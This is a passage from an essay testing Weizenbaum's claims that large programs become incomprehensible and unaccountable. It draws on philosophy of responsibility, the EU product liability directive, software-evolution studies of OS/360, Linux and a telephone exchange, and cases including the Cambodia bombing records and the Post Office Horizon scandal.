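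A better reading is that the earlier passage describes how people behave and the later one describes how they ought to. Nobody in the Pentagon accepts responsibility or is made to, but they are still responsible. This fits Weizenbaum's remark that most of the harm computers can do depends more on the properties people attribute to them than on what the machines can actually do. It also makes the moral claim weaker than it sounds, because an incomprehensible program then gives people a pretext for evading responsibility without removing it. The pretext can still do a great deal of damage if a whole institution accepts it.

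### A human must answer, but which one?

Kuipers discussed responsibility in notes on Weizenbaum's book that he sent to McCarthy in March 1976. He wrote them to set out the book's good points, which he thought Weizenbaum often made poorly, and he mostly agreed with Weizenbaum on this subject. Kuipers wrote that people use computers as tools and should bear the responsibility for what they do with them. He acknowledged that computers are much more capable than other machines of independent and unanticipated action. But he insisted that a human must answer for whatever a machine does until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. He thought it particularly important for the general public to hear this.

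Kuipers's rule is sensible for institutions because it stops people from using the excuse that the computer did it, but it doesn't specify which human to blame. The heating company has forty programmers, several managers and an installer, and blaming any one of them would satisfy the rule. It would be quite unfair to blame whoever happened to be on duty. The rule works much better for deciding who must pay, since a company can agree in advance to cover costs it could not have foreseen.

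At the time, some people proposed holding machines responsible. Rosenberg cites Howard Thompson, who wrote a book on joint decisions by people and machines and wanted the machine to be responsible for its share. Rosenberg asked what machine responsibility could possibly mean in a human world. A program cannot pay compensation or lose its job, so nobody bears the share of responsibility assigned to it.

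She also found in Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc.* a motive for passing decisions to machines. Wiener described a kind of "gadget worshiper" who wants to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision. He shifts the responsibility to chance, to superiors whose policies he may not question, or to a mechanical device that he cannot fully understand but presumes to be objective. The system's incomprehensibility helps him, because nobody can expect him to have understood it.

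Rosenberg agreed with Weizenbaum that large systems have no identifiable group of authors. She thought that accountability for their reliability was so vaguely defined and so widely distributed that it hardly existed. But she blamed the trust people place in systems they cannot understand. People rarely have time to redo such a system's work, so they go from relying on it to trusting it without justification. She thought this trust made them vulnerable to the system's effects.

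This improves on "no authors", because people can give or withhold trust. Rosenberg wanted designers to make clear which standards a system meets, and users to keep within those limits. She added that society exercises its responsibility for technology by default, since people who do not object tacitly approve. She also suggested considering whether computer professionals could be sued or jailed for producing unacceptable systems.

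Her account has two weaknesses. First, employees are often not free to withhold their trust. She herself wrote that people who suggested checking up on computers seemed behind the times to their colleagues and might lose a promotion over it. If so, much of the blame for misplaced trust belongs to the employers who punish doubt. Second, the person who gets hurt has often not trusted anything. The tenant did not choose the controller and may not have known that it contained a program.

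### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, not computers. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson was dissatisfied with the two common answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole organisation. The person at the top may have had little to do with the decision, and if everyone is to blame, no individual has to answer for anything in particular.

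Thompson preferred to judge each official personally, by asking whether that person's act or failure to act contributed to the outcome, and whether the person acted out of excusable ignorance or under compulsion. A contribution does not have to be the only cause, or even a necessary one. Like Weizenbaum, Thompson gave little weight to the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. On this view, a person does not become less responsible because more people share the responsibility.

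Thompson's test would excuse most of the heating company's forty programmers, who could not have known how their patches would interact, but not the manager who cancelled the tests. But somebody has to find out what each person did and knew. If the programmers have left and nobody recorded why they made their changes, that evidence is lost. Weizenbaum's incomprehensible systems therefore make it hard to hold people responsible, even if he was wrong that no responsible people exist.

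The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands into computing in the 1990s. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), she treated it as one of four barriers to accountability. The second is the habit of regarding bugs as inevitable, so that no particular bug is anyone's fault. The third is the use of the computer as a scapegoat, since it is a plausible culprit and blaming it avoids confronting a colleague. Conversely, in Britain's Post Office Horizon case, prosecutors blamed people for shortfalls that came from faulty software. The fourth is ownership without liability, where software companies claim the rights of owners over their programs but disclaim responsibility in their licences for what the programs do.

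None of these barriers requires a program to be incomprehensible. A small, clear program with a bug can leave its victims just as helpless if the licence excludes all claims and no one accepts responsibility. Nissenbaum's list therefore suggests that Weizenbaum blamed complexity for some problems caused by arrangements people had made to suit themselves. People could change those arrangements, and she recommended an explicit standard of care for software and strict liability, meaning that a producer pays for harm from a defective product whether or not the producer was careless.

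### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias thought that no such reform would solve the problem posed by some machines. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), he started from the usual view that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can acquire behaviour that its makers could not have predicted and its operators cannot correct in time. It would be unjust to blame these people and meaningless to blame the machine. Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close.

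Suppose the heating controller has no patches but learns from each household when to fire the boiler. Somebody could have kept better records of the patched version or tested more combinations, but Matthias would say that no amount of diligence would have let the makers of the learning version foresee what it learned in this particular flat. His argument therefore applies even if the original programmers are still there and the program has been well maintained. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), made a similar argument about war, where Weizenbaum had begun. He argued that if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, neither its programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be blamed, so using such weapons would be unethical.

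Critics answered that people can be responsible for a harm without having foreseen it in detail. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden is responsible if it bites a visitor, even if he could not have predicted which one, because he knew the animal was dangerous. Similarly, a company that knowingly releases a machine whose behaviour it cannot predict has chosen to risk other people's safety. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that the technology does not make a responsibility gap inevitable, because whether one opens depends on the choices people make about design and about who is accountable for what.

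This reply covers reckless companies but not careful ones. Suppose thorough tests show that the learning controller overheats on one night in ten million, and that the thermostat it replaces overheated on five in ten million. Releasing the controller is then the right decision, though it will eventually scald somebody. Nobody deserves blame for that injury, but the same was true of many injuries from old thermostats, and few people thought this threatened the idea of responsibility. When the makers have been honest and careful, the injuries that remain are ordinary accidents, and the victims need compensation more than they need someone to blame.

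In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that such a gap exists, partly because there are several ways to hold someone responsible, and some remain available when blame does not. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), kept the idea but distinguished gaps in blame from gaps in people's ability to explain and justify decisions, in officials' accountability to the public, and in engineers' sense of their own duties. Their approach seems more useful, since a government office might promptly compensate every victim of its program and still be unable to explain its decisions to any of them.

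### Liability without understanding

The law can make someone pay without settling any of these questions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on defective products does this for software, which it explicitly counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test concerns what the product does, so a judge can often apply it without knowing how the code works.

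The scalded tenant would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective, so she may not need a computer expert.

A harder case would be an illness that she attributes to fumes from the boiler, where other causes are possible and the evidence is hard to find in the software. Once she has made her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it has. According to the explanatory recitals in the text from the Council of the European Union, this can include documents the company must create by compiling the available evidence. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect.

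The tenant may still be unable to make sense of the evidence after the company discloses everything. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity, or something similar, makes the proof excessively difficult for her and she shows that the defect or the link is likely. According to the Council's text, a claimant in a case about an AI system does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove.

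The company may rebut any of these presumptions, but to do so it would probably have to show what its program did that night, which will be difficult if it no longer understands the program. The rule therefore makes the company more likely to pay when nobody can explain the system, the opposite of the advantage that Wiener's gadget worshiper hoped for.

The European Union also dealt with the problem of many hands by letting a victim claim full compensation from any one of the businesses liable for the same damage. The businesses then divide the cost among themselves. The maker of the boiler is liable for a defective software component that it built in, and the maker of the component is generally liable too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable. No contract can exclude or limit these claims, which removes Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability in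 cases the directive covers.

The rules on patches address the situation Weizenbaum described, in which nobody dares to change a system. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update that was needed for safety. So the heating company is liable if a patch makes the boiler dangerous, and also if it leaves a known danger unpatched for fear of breaking something else. An outside firm that substantially modifies the product and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

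One defence comes close to reopening Matthias's gap. A company does not have to pay if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The departure of its programmers would not help it, because the test is what anyone could have known, not what the company knew. But the maker of a learning system might argue that nobody could have found the fault. A recital in the Council's text states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Recitals guide interpretation, however, while the defence is in a binding article, so courts will have to work out how the two fit together.

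They have not had the chance yet. An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and in early October 2026 member states still had two months to pass them. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the deadline as 9 December 2026. Under a correction published in May 2026, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older software is not covered merely because it is still running, but a substantial modification can bring it under the rules, because the Council's text treats the modified product as newly supplied. It is less clear how a court would treat many small patches, none of them substantial.

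The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work at all. If a program wrongly refuses someone a loan or a state benefit, that person has usually suffered none of these harms and would have to rely on other laws. The directive applies only to products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity, so it does not cover a government that chooses bombing targets with software it developed for its own military use.

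## Measurements of how large programs change and who still knows them

When Weizenbaum's article came out, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady at IBM had already begun to count the changes that programmers made to a large program. They studied what happened to OS/360, the operating system whose construction Brooks had managed, once customers were using it. Lehman wrote an internal report on the programming process in 1969, and he and Belady wrote a joint one in 1971.

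### OS/360, release by release

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, used IBM's records of successive versions of OS/360 released to customers. The records gave the date and size of each release and the number of modules that programmers had added, deleted or changed. A module was a unit in which IBM built and stored the system. Belady and Lehman admitted that this definition was imprecise, and such a module did not necessarily hide its internal workings from the others. OS/360 was about twelve years old and had gone through more than twenty releases. They left out the first, because no outside users had yet reported faults in it, and another that was not on the main line of development, which left 21 sets of observations.

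OS/360 grew by about 200 modules per release, but the releases came further and further apart, so its growth per year slowed. While preparing a release, programmers gave some kind of attention to about eleven modules a day. This average hardly changed in almost a decade, although IBM changed its methods, its tools and the size of its staff.

The share of the system that programmers handled for each release did change. Belady and Lehman fitted a curve to it:

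share handled = 0.14 + 0.0012 × R²

Here R is the release's place in the sequence. The curve gives the share of modules handled as 17 per cent for the fifth release and 62 per cent for the twentieth. According to their separate formula for size, the system had 1,760 modules at the fifth release and 4,760 at the twentieth. So programmers handled about 300 modules for the fifth release and about 2,950 for the twentieth, although the system gained about 200 modules each time. At eleven modules a day, and ignoring the overlap between releases, the fifth release would have taken 27 days of work and the twentieth 268.

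Belady and Lehman used this share as their measure of complexity but called it "clearly inadequate" because it doesn't separate the state of the system from the kind of work people were doing. Programmers who handled 3,000 modules may have made one change that spread to all of them or a thousand small changes that each stayed local. IBM may simply have put more changes into the later releases. The steady gain of 200 modules is some evidence against this, though programmers can add a lot of functionality inside existing modules.

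The data also show some sign of the patching that Minsky had described. When programmers worked faster, they handled a larger share of the system in the same release. Belady and Lehman inferred that hurried teams made more errors and then removed the symptoms of a fault without finding its cause. Several participants and observers independently reached the same conclusion.

IBM could also overload the system. Net growth in three releases far exceeded the usual ceiling of about 400 modules. One of these releases was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two were late and performed disappointingly. At release 20 the operating system split into at least two independent systems, which was also unplanned. This was expensive, but IBM kept releasing OS/360.

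### The laws of software evolution

From these figures and the general experience of the trade, Belady and Lehman drew three "laws":

1. People keep changing a program for as long as they use it, until they judge it cheaper to freeze it and build a new one.
2. The program becomes more disordered with time unless somebody works to prevent it.
3. Its growth looks erratic from one release to the next but follows a regular long-term trend, because the organisation reacts to growth that is too fast or too slow.

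Lehman later added other laws, including the conservation of familiarity, which directly concerns understanding. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lehman's laws of software evolution*, excessive growth diminishes people's mastery of a system, so the average growth per release stays the same. Loss of mastery is the law's explanation for the steady growth rate, but the OS/360 records contain no measurement of mastery.

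The law of increasing disorder is close to Weizenbaum's argument, except that it allows people to stop the process. Belady and Lehman simulated managers who divided a fixed budget between new work and upkeep, which included documentation and training. Managers who neglected upkeep got more new work done at first, and then less, as the accumulated complexity used up the budget. They became alarmed, paid for upkeep until things improved, and then relaxed again. Complexity still rose in the long run, but how fast it rose depended on what the managers did.

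Another of their models shows why repairs can make a program harder to understand even if the number of faults stays the same. In each round of repairs, the team removes some faults, misses others and introduces new ones. After a few rounds, a given fault may be one the team missed while repairing an error it had introduced in an even earlier repair. Every round doubles the number of possible histories, so at the seventh step there are 2⁶ = 64 of them. Belady and Lehman argued that a team cannot maintain a system well unless it can tell old faults from new ones, which requires knowing the system's history as well as its present state. Nobody sorted the real faults of OS/360 into these 64 classes, but the model does explain why it could matter that the people who remember the repairs have gone.

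The laws have attracted much criticism. Shape of Code's *Lehman ‘laws’ of software evolution* (2019), a blog post, counts only 19 data points for OS/360, notes that some values differ between published graphs, and calls the laws so vague that they are difficult to disprove. The law of disorder does have this defect, because any fall in disorder can be explained by saying that somebody did the work needed to reduce it. The post also says that the laws cannot be used to make predictions. Belady and Lehman did report successful forecasts for OS/360, but they made them by extending that system's curves.

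The Mozilla web browser shows how hard the law is to test. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) reports that a redesign reduced the coupling between Mozilla's parts (how much they depend on one another), and that the coupling stayed low as the program grew. The review treats this as evidence against the law, but the law makes an exception for work such as a redesign. Mozilla is better evidence against Weizenbaum, who thought that people could only add to such programs.

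Belady and Lehman later reported in *The Characteristics of Large Systems* that work proceeded at a steady rate on other programs too. Programmers handled about six modules a day on DOS/360, a smaller IBM operating system, and about eight on a major military stock-control system. People were evidently able to keep changing the stock-control system, though unlike Weizenbaum's military examples, it did not choose targets or simulate wars.

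Belady and Lehman shared Weizenbaum's view that large programs become incomprehensible even to their builders, although their figures alone did not establish this. They thought that once a project needs about eight people and a second level of management, no individual or informal team understands the whole program. They also described how companies assigned newly hired programmers to fix faults, as a way of learning the system, while promoting the people who knew it best. If this was common, a program could lose the people who understood it even if they stayed at the company.

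### Code decay in a telephone exchange

Eick, Graves and colleagues (2001), in *Does Code Decay?*, had much richer data. They examined more than fifteen years of recorded changes to the software of a telephone switching system, the equipment that connects calls. It had about 100 million lines of source code in some 5,000 modules, and more than 10,000 programmers had worked on it. (A module in this study was simply a directory of files.)

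They defined code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judging by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. Decayed code may still work correctly and may even be gaining value, since the changes that make it harder to work on also give customers what they want. For example, the designers of the switch had assumed that a subscriber's telephone stays in one place, and programmers later had to add support for mobile phones that move from one radio cell to another. Changes that violate the original design in this way are difficult to make and can make later changes difficult too.

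Eick and colleagues found that each change tended to touch more of the code over the years. Network diagrams showed the division into modules breaking down. Faults were concentrated where programmers had recently made large changes, and signs of decay helped to predict how much effort a change would take. Eick and colleagues called the evidence "mixed, but on the whole persuasive". It was consistent with the programmers' almost unanimous feeling that the code was getting harder to maintain.

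The spread of changes may have had another cause besides decay. At first each programmer owned certain modules and made all the changes to them. One of the organisations involved then gave each programmer a feature instead, such as call waiting, and let them change any code that feature required. Eick and colleagues recognised that this could have altered the pattern of recorded changes even if the code had become no harder to work on.

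The concentration of faults in recently changed code also has two possible explanations. Programmers may have made mistakes because they did not understand the code they were changing, as Weizenbaum would have expected, or because new code usually contains mistakes. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (1998), a related analysis of change records from a very large, long-lived system, found that the history of changes generally predicted faults better than measurements of the code itself did. Eick and colleagues mention a study of business programs in which complexity, modularity and frequency of change accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in how often programmers had to make repairs.

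The telephone programmers also kept something like the records that Lampson had called for. Each request for a change to a module carried a note in English explaining to other programmers what had changed and why. The notes had no set format, and programmers often called their own work a "kludge", a fix they knew to be clumsy. Still, a later programmer could look up why a line was there, which Weizenbaum had assumed to be impossible. Eick and colleagues listed staff turnover as a risk because it degrades an organisation's knowledge of its code, but they could not readily detect it in the database.

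### Linux grows faster than expected

Linux is an operating system whose code anyone may read and modify. Godfrey and Tu (2000), in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, measured 96 versions of its kernel, the core of the system, from March 1994 to January 2000. They expected growth to slow down as the kernel became larger and more complex, as Lehman's work suggested. Instead it sped up. The first official version had about 165,000 lines, and by January 2000 there were some 2.2 million. Leaving out comments and blank lines, Godfrey and Tu found that the development versions closely followed this formula:

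lines of code = 0.21 × d² + 252 × d + 90,055

Here d is the number of days since the first official version. The formula implies that the kernel gained about 120,000 lines in its first year and 344,000 in its fifth. The law of smooth growth did not fit either, since some updates were a few hundred bytes and others were several megabytes.

Godfrey and Tu also looked for signs of poor upkeep. Comments and blank lines stayed at 28 to 30 per cent of the code throughout, which they considered healthy. A falling share often means that programmers are neglecting the code, and a sharply rising share often means that the code has become hard to follow without extra explanation. A steady share is only weak evidence that programmers understand the code, because comments may be out of date or wrong.

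*A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel* (2024) attributes much of the kernel's growth to new device drivers, which operate particular pieces of hardware such as a printer or a disk. Someone who works on one driver can usually ignore the rest, which partly explains how the kernel could grow so fast. The earlier example of twenty patches in four modules had 144 cases to check. A fifth module with five more patches would raise the number to 5 × 32 + 2⁵ = 192, whereas in an undivided program the same patches would raise it from about one million to more than 33 million. If new code is mostly added as separate modules, a program can grow a great deal without becoming much harder to understand.

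Drivers do depend on the kernel, though, so programmers may have to update many of them when the kernel changes. *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* (2025) presents test cases for this problem and a method for having language models do the updating. It also describes the kernel as still expanding, with specialised subsystems and a diverse community shaping its growth. According to the 2024 analysis, programmers also restructure the kernel continuously and heavily. If Weizenbaum's argument held for Linux, they would have had to stop restructuring it long ago.

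Linux is probably unusual, since many other free programs have grown at a roughly steady rate, but it is not the only exception to Lehman's laws. *Growth, evolution, and structural change in open source software* (Godfrey and Tu, 2001) reported that several open-source systems appeared to break some of them. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) found that data from open-source projects mostly disagreed with the law of smooth growth. It also pointed out that Lehman had worked mainly on privately managed projects and had expected the law to depend on the practices of the time. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) noted that researchers were still publishing conflicting studies after more than forty years.

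Godfrey and Tu also mention the programming language Perl, which fits Weizenbaum's description better. The people in charge of it had decided on a massive redesign because its core had become almost unmaintainable. One of them, Chip Salzenberg, said that newcomers needed "indoctrination in all the mysteries" before they could make significant changes without breaking more than they added. The core was very close to incomprehensible, although some people evidently knew it well enough to change it.

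Linux may also have avoided a slowdown because more and more people worked on it. By 2000 its list of major contributors had over 300 names. In one of Belady and Lehman's models, a program stops growing when repairs take up all of its programmers' time, so adding programmers lets it grow larger. If too many of them then leave, the program may already be too big for those who remain, and errors accumulate.

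### The truck factor

Programmers call the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave most of a program's files without anyone who knows them the "truck factor". The name comes from the question of how many developers a truck would have to hit before the project was in serious trouble.

To compute the truck factor, researchers first decide who knows each file. They usually judge this from the record of changes, giving a developer credit for creating the file and for each later change, and reducing that credit when other people change the file. They then remove the developer who knows the most files, count the files that no remaining developer knows, and repeat until that count passes a threshold, often half of all files.

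Suppose a program has ten files, of which A knows five, B three and C two, with no overlap. If A leaves, five files are orphaned, which is exactly half. If B leaves as well, eight are. The truck factor is therefore 2 if the threshold is more than half of the files, but 1 if it is at least half. Such a small difference in the definition can matter a lot in a small project.

Sharing knowledge raises the truck factor. Suppose D joins and learns all five of A's files. Any two departures would now orphan at most five files, and three people, such as A, B and D, would have to leave to orphan eight. The truck factor has risen to 3 without any change to the program.

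Guilherme Avelino and colleagues applied such a method to popular open-source projects in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) and found that most depended on very few people. In *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Avelino and other colleagues studied projects that had lost their main developers. Many never recovered, but a substantial minority did because new people took over the work. The newcomers did so mainly because they used the software themselves.

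This supports Weizenbaum's fear that the people who know a program may leave it, but not his assumption that nobody can replace them. He thought dependence would keep people tied to programs they could no longer understand, but here dependence gave some of them a reason to learn the program. Open-source projects make this unusually easy because anyone can read the code, whereas a bank's customers cannot volunteer to maintain the software they depend on.

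A high truck factor does not show that anyone understands the whole program. In the example with twenty patches, three people could know each patch thoroughly while nobody knows how they all interact. The method also treats all files as equal, so it would count the loss of C's two files as minor even if the other eight could not run without them. It can also count a developer who wrote a file ten years ago and has since forgotten it, but not one who has read the file carefully and never changed it.

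### Signs of understanding

All of these measurements are indirect signs of understanding. Size is a weak one, because a large program can be easy to follow if most of it repeats a simple pattern, and a short one can baffle everybody. Coupling is a better sign, because programmers have to consider more of the code when its parts depend heavily on one another, but a good theory of the subject may still let them predict the effects of a change. Staff turnover shows who has left, but a project may lose very little if they taught their successors well.

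The records bear more directly on one of the tests Rosenberg proposed, being able to change a system safely. On that test the evidence partly supports Weizenbaum. Organisations kept large programs for many years and kept adding to them, and the work became harder on the telephone switch and probably on OS/360. But he was wrong to expect that a substantial change would very likely leave such a program inoperable. By about the twentieth release, IBM's programmers were handling more than half of OS/360 each time, and customers still received a working system, though it was sometimes late or slow.

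They could do this without understanding everything, because they could test a change before releasing it and correct it afterwards. But Belady and Lehman pointed out that tests can show that a program has faults, not that it has none, and that each release revealed new faults because customers used the system in ways the testers had not foreseen.

The choice of systems also favours the optimists. Telephone companies and IBM paid people to keep changing their programs, and the Linux programmers were eager to change theirs. A program that everyone is afraid to touch has no new releases for researchers to count and no recent changes from which to measure decay. The programs that best fit Weizenbaum's description are therefore the least likely to appear in studies like these.

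## Case reports from systems in use

An investigation into a failure sometimes shows whether anyone could explain the program when it went wrong, which a record of changes seldom does. Weizenbaum warned that nobody understood such systems, nobody could substantially change them, and nobody answered for what they did. Each of these claims can be checked against a single system.

### The balloons of 1971

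The balloons whose destruction Weizenbaum cited belonged to Eole, a French experiment to study the winds of the Southern Hemisphere. The French space agency, CNES, released them from Argentina to drift at a height of about 12 kilometres, while a satellite located each one and collected its readings. The satellite's normal functions included destroying balloons. NASA's press release *French Weather Satellite Launch August 16* (1971) explained that the satellite would send a command to destroy balloons that strayed out of the experiment area, to spare the scientists data they did not need.

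On 11 September the control station at Brétigny, in France, sent the destruct command by mistake. NASA's *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1971* (2023) puts the loss at 70 of the 135 balloons then flying, compared with the 117 that Weizenbaum gave. The experiment's scientists later gave a figure of about 100 and blamed an operator who had incorrectly entered the satellite's schedule for one orbit.

Weizenbaum called this a "computer programming error", which may be true in the loose sense that entering a schedule of commands is a way of programming a satellite. But the satellite did what its designers had built it to do, and the people in charge could say what had gone wrong. CNES retrained the station's staff and designed an alarm to go off before anyone sent certain critical commands, including the one that destroyed balloons. According to NASA, the mistake delayed the start of the experiment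 by 7 to 10 days and was not expected to harm the results much. By November, 280 balloons were flying at once.

None of the three claims fits this case. If there is a lesson about design, it is that a single wrong entry could bring down half the balloons, apparently without a warning. The designers could have foreseen that without studying their program deeply.

### The falsified records of Cambodia

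In 1969 and 1970, American B-52s secretly bombed Cambodia, and the military's records placed the attacks in South Vietnam. Weizenbaum wrote in his 1976 book that the Pentagon's computers had been "fixed" to turn genuine field reports into false ones, and that officials believed the false reports because they came from a computer.

In 1973, Major Hal Knight told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen bombing missions. He had supervised the crews of a radar station at Bien Hoa, South Vietnam, that guided bombers to their targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia*, a courier brought him the new targets in a plain manila envelope on the afternoon before a mission, and his crews prepared the calculations and computer input tapes. The bombers took off as if to attack South Vietnam and changed course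 in flight. Afterwards, the records of the real strikes were destroyed, and reports were filed giving the original targets. American Heritage's *Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* describes a dual reporting system that put false information into the Pentagon's computers.

If that is right, nobody needed to tamper with the programs. A computer that receives a false location and later prints it is working correctly, and even a program that was easy to understand would have printed the same false location. Knowing how the computer worked would not have kept the people who read the reports from being misled about the bombing.

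Senior officers had deliberately kept many people ignorant. On the bombers, only the pilots and navigators knew the real targets. Selected officials learned the truth through what Air & Space Forces Magazine calls "back-channel" communications. The Senate could also identify people responsible for the deception. Melvin Laird, the former defence secretary, denied for three weeks that he had ordered any falsification. The committee then released a top-secret memorandum of 20 November 1969. According to TIME's *The World*, it showed that he had approved false reporting to hide the raids.

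The record of the hearings, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Bombing in Cambodia* (1973), runs to 512 pages and covers 16 July to 9 August. On 13 June, senators had already asked about falsified bombing reports at a hearing on the nomination of a new secretary of the Air Force (included in Clemson University's list of hearings on the air war). People did have to explain themselves in public, but they faced few consequences. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against an article of impeachment that charged President Nixon with concealing the bombing.

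This is a case of deceit, and it supports only a weak form of Weizenbaum's third claim. Officials escaped punishment although investigators knew what they had done. His point about trust is stronger, because a false report may well be more convincing when it comes from a computer. But the hearings were about who falsified the reports, so they are poor evidence of how much the computer's involvement led readers to believe them.

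### Old systems in the US government

The US government runs many programs old enough to have lost their original programmers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in May 2016 that a system that coordinated the country's nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Individual Master File, the tax service's main record of individual taxpayers' accounts, was more than fifty years old. Its programmers wrote it in assembly language, which is laborious to read because it closely follows the machine's elementary operations.

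The same report describes how the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, had rehired retired employees to maintain its programs in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Some people evidently still understood these programs. But an agency that depends on retired employees has a low truck factor, meaning that the loss of a few people could leave it unable to maintain its programs, and it cannot keep rehiring them for long.

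In 2019 the GAO identified ten critical legacy systems that most needed replacing. They were between 8 and 51 years old and cost about $337 million a year to run. In July 2025 it found that agencies had completed the work on only three of them. Of the eleven systems it listed that year as most in need of replacement, eight used outdated languages, seven had known security weaknesses, and four relied on hardware or software their suppliers no longer supported.

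According to the 2025 report, the government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 per cent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes the running costs of new systems as well as old ones, so it does not measure the cost of old code alone. Any organisation that uses computers for a long time will spend a good deal on keeping them going.

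The Individual Master File is the best test of whether such systems can be changed. In the 2000s the tax service tried to replace it with a new database, moved some of the simpler tax returns across, and then gave up that plan for another. In 2012 it switched the old file, by then about half a century old, from weekly to daily processing. The system still worked after this substantial change, but the tax service kept postponing the replacement of the core code that calculates what people owe. The 2012 change shows that Weizenbaum was wrong to say nobody could substantially alter such a program, though he was right that an organisation may find it extremely hard to get rid of one.

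Replacements can also fail for reasons that have little to do with old code. In 2005 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) abandoned its Virtual Case File, a new system for managing investigations, after spending about $170 million. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed poorly defined and changing requirements and weak management. The FBI's next system, Sentinel, went into full use in July 2012 after delays of its own. The two projects differed largely in how people ran them, and the second succeeded without anyone first having to recover a lost understanding of the old system.

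The GAO's reports offer little support for Weizenbaum's argument about responsibility. The GAO names the agencies concerned and asks them for plans with milestones, though the slow progress since 2019 suggests that being named puts little pressure on them. The reports cover upkeep and don't follow individual decisions to see whether a taxpayer or pensioner could get an explanation.

### Post Office Horizon

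The British Post Office's Horizon system is a much more serious case, because courts sent people to prison based on its accounts. The computer company ICL, which became part of Fujitsu, built Horizon to record sales and keep the accounts in thousands of branches, and the Post Office began introducing it in 1999. Subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran most of the branches under contract, had to explain any difference between Horizon's figures and the cash in the till, and usually had to pay any shortfall. Many used their savings. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most of them.

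Part of the software was already a patchwork before the system reached most branches. In 1998 an internal review examined the code that handled transactions at the counter and found much of it very poor. To reverse the sign of a number, one routine tested whether the number was negative, then took its absolute value if it was and subtracted twice the number from itself if it was not. A minus sign would have done the same. The routine gave the right answer, but the reviewers took it as a sign of what the rest was like and recommended rewriting this part of the system. Managers decided instead to accept the cost of maintaining it, the choice Rosenberg had described twenty years before.

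Some of the faults that followed were simple to describe once someone had traced them. In 2015, at Dalmellington in Scotland, a screen failed to clear when a member of staff recorded a delivery of £8,000 to a smaller branch. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found 112 occurrences of the same fault over about five years.

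Another fault is named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. A terminal could fail to register what another terminal in the same branch had done, so the same transfer might go into the accounts twice. The cause was in software that Fujitsu had bought from another company. In February 2006 a Fujitsu engineer wrote that the problem had been around for years and affected a number of sites most weeks.

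The former subpostmaster Alan Bates led a group of 555 claimants who sued the Post Office over Horizon, its branch accounting system. In his judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The version that replaced it in 2010 was better but still had a significant number of faults, and the one introduced in 2017 was far more robust. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

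Fujitsu knew a good deal about the faults because its support staff kept a log of known errors. Some of that knowledge reached the Post Office. In 2010 people from both organisations discussed a fault that made the accounts of about sixty branches internally inconsistent. A note of the discussion included a warning that if the fault became widely known, it might affect legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures.

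That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran the branch at West Byfleet in Surrey, of stealing £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. Her lawyers had asked for information about Horizon's faults, and her expert could only suggest kinds of error that might have occurred. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, gave evidence for the prosecution. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting after that, but did not tell the people already convicted about Clarke's advice.

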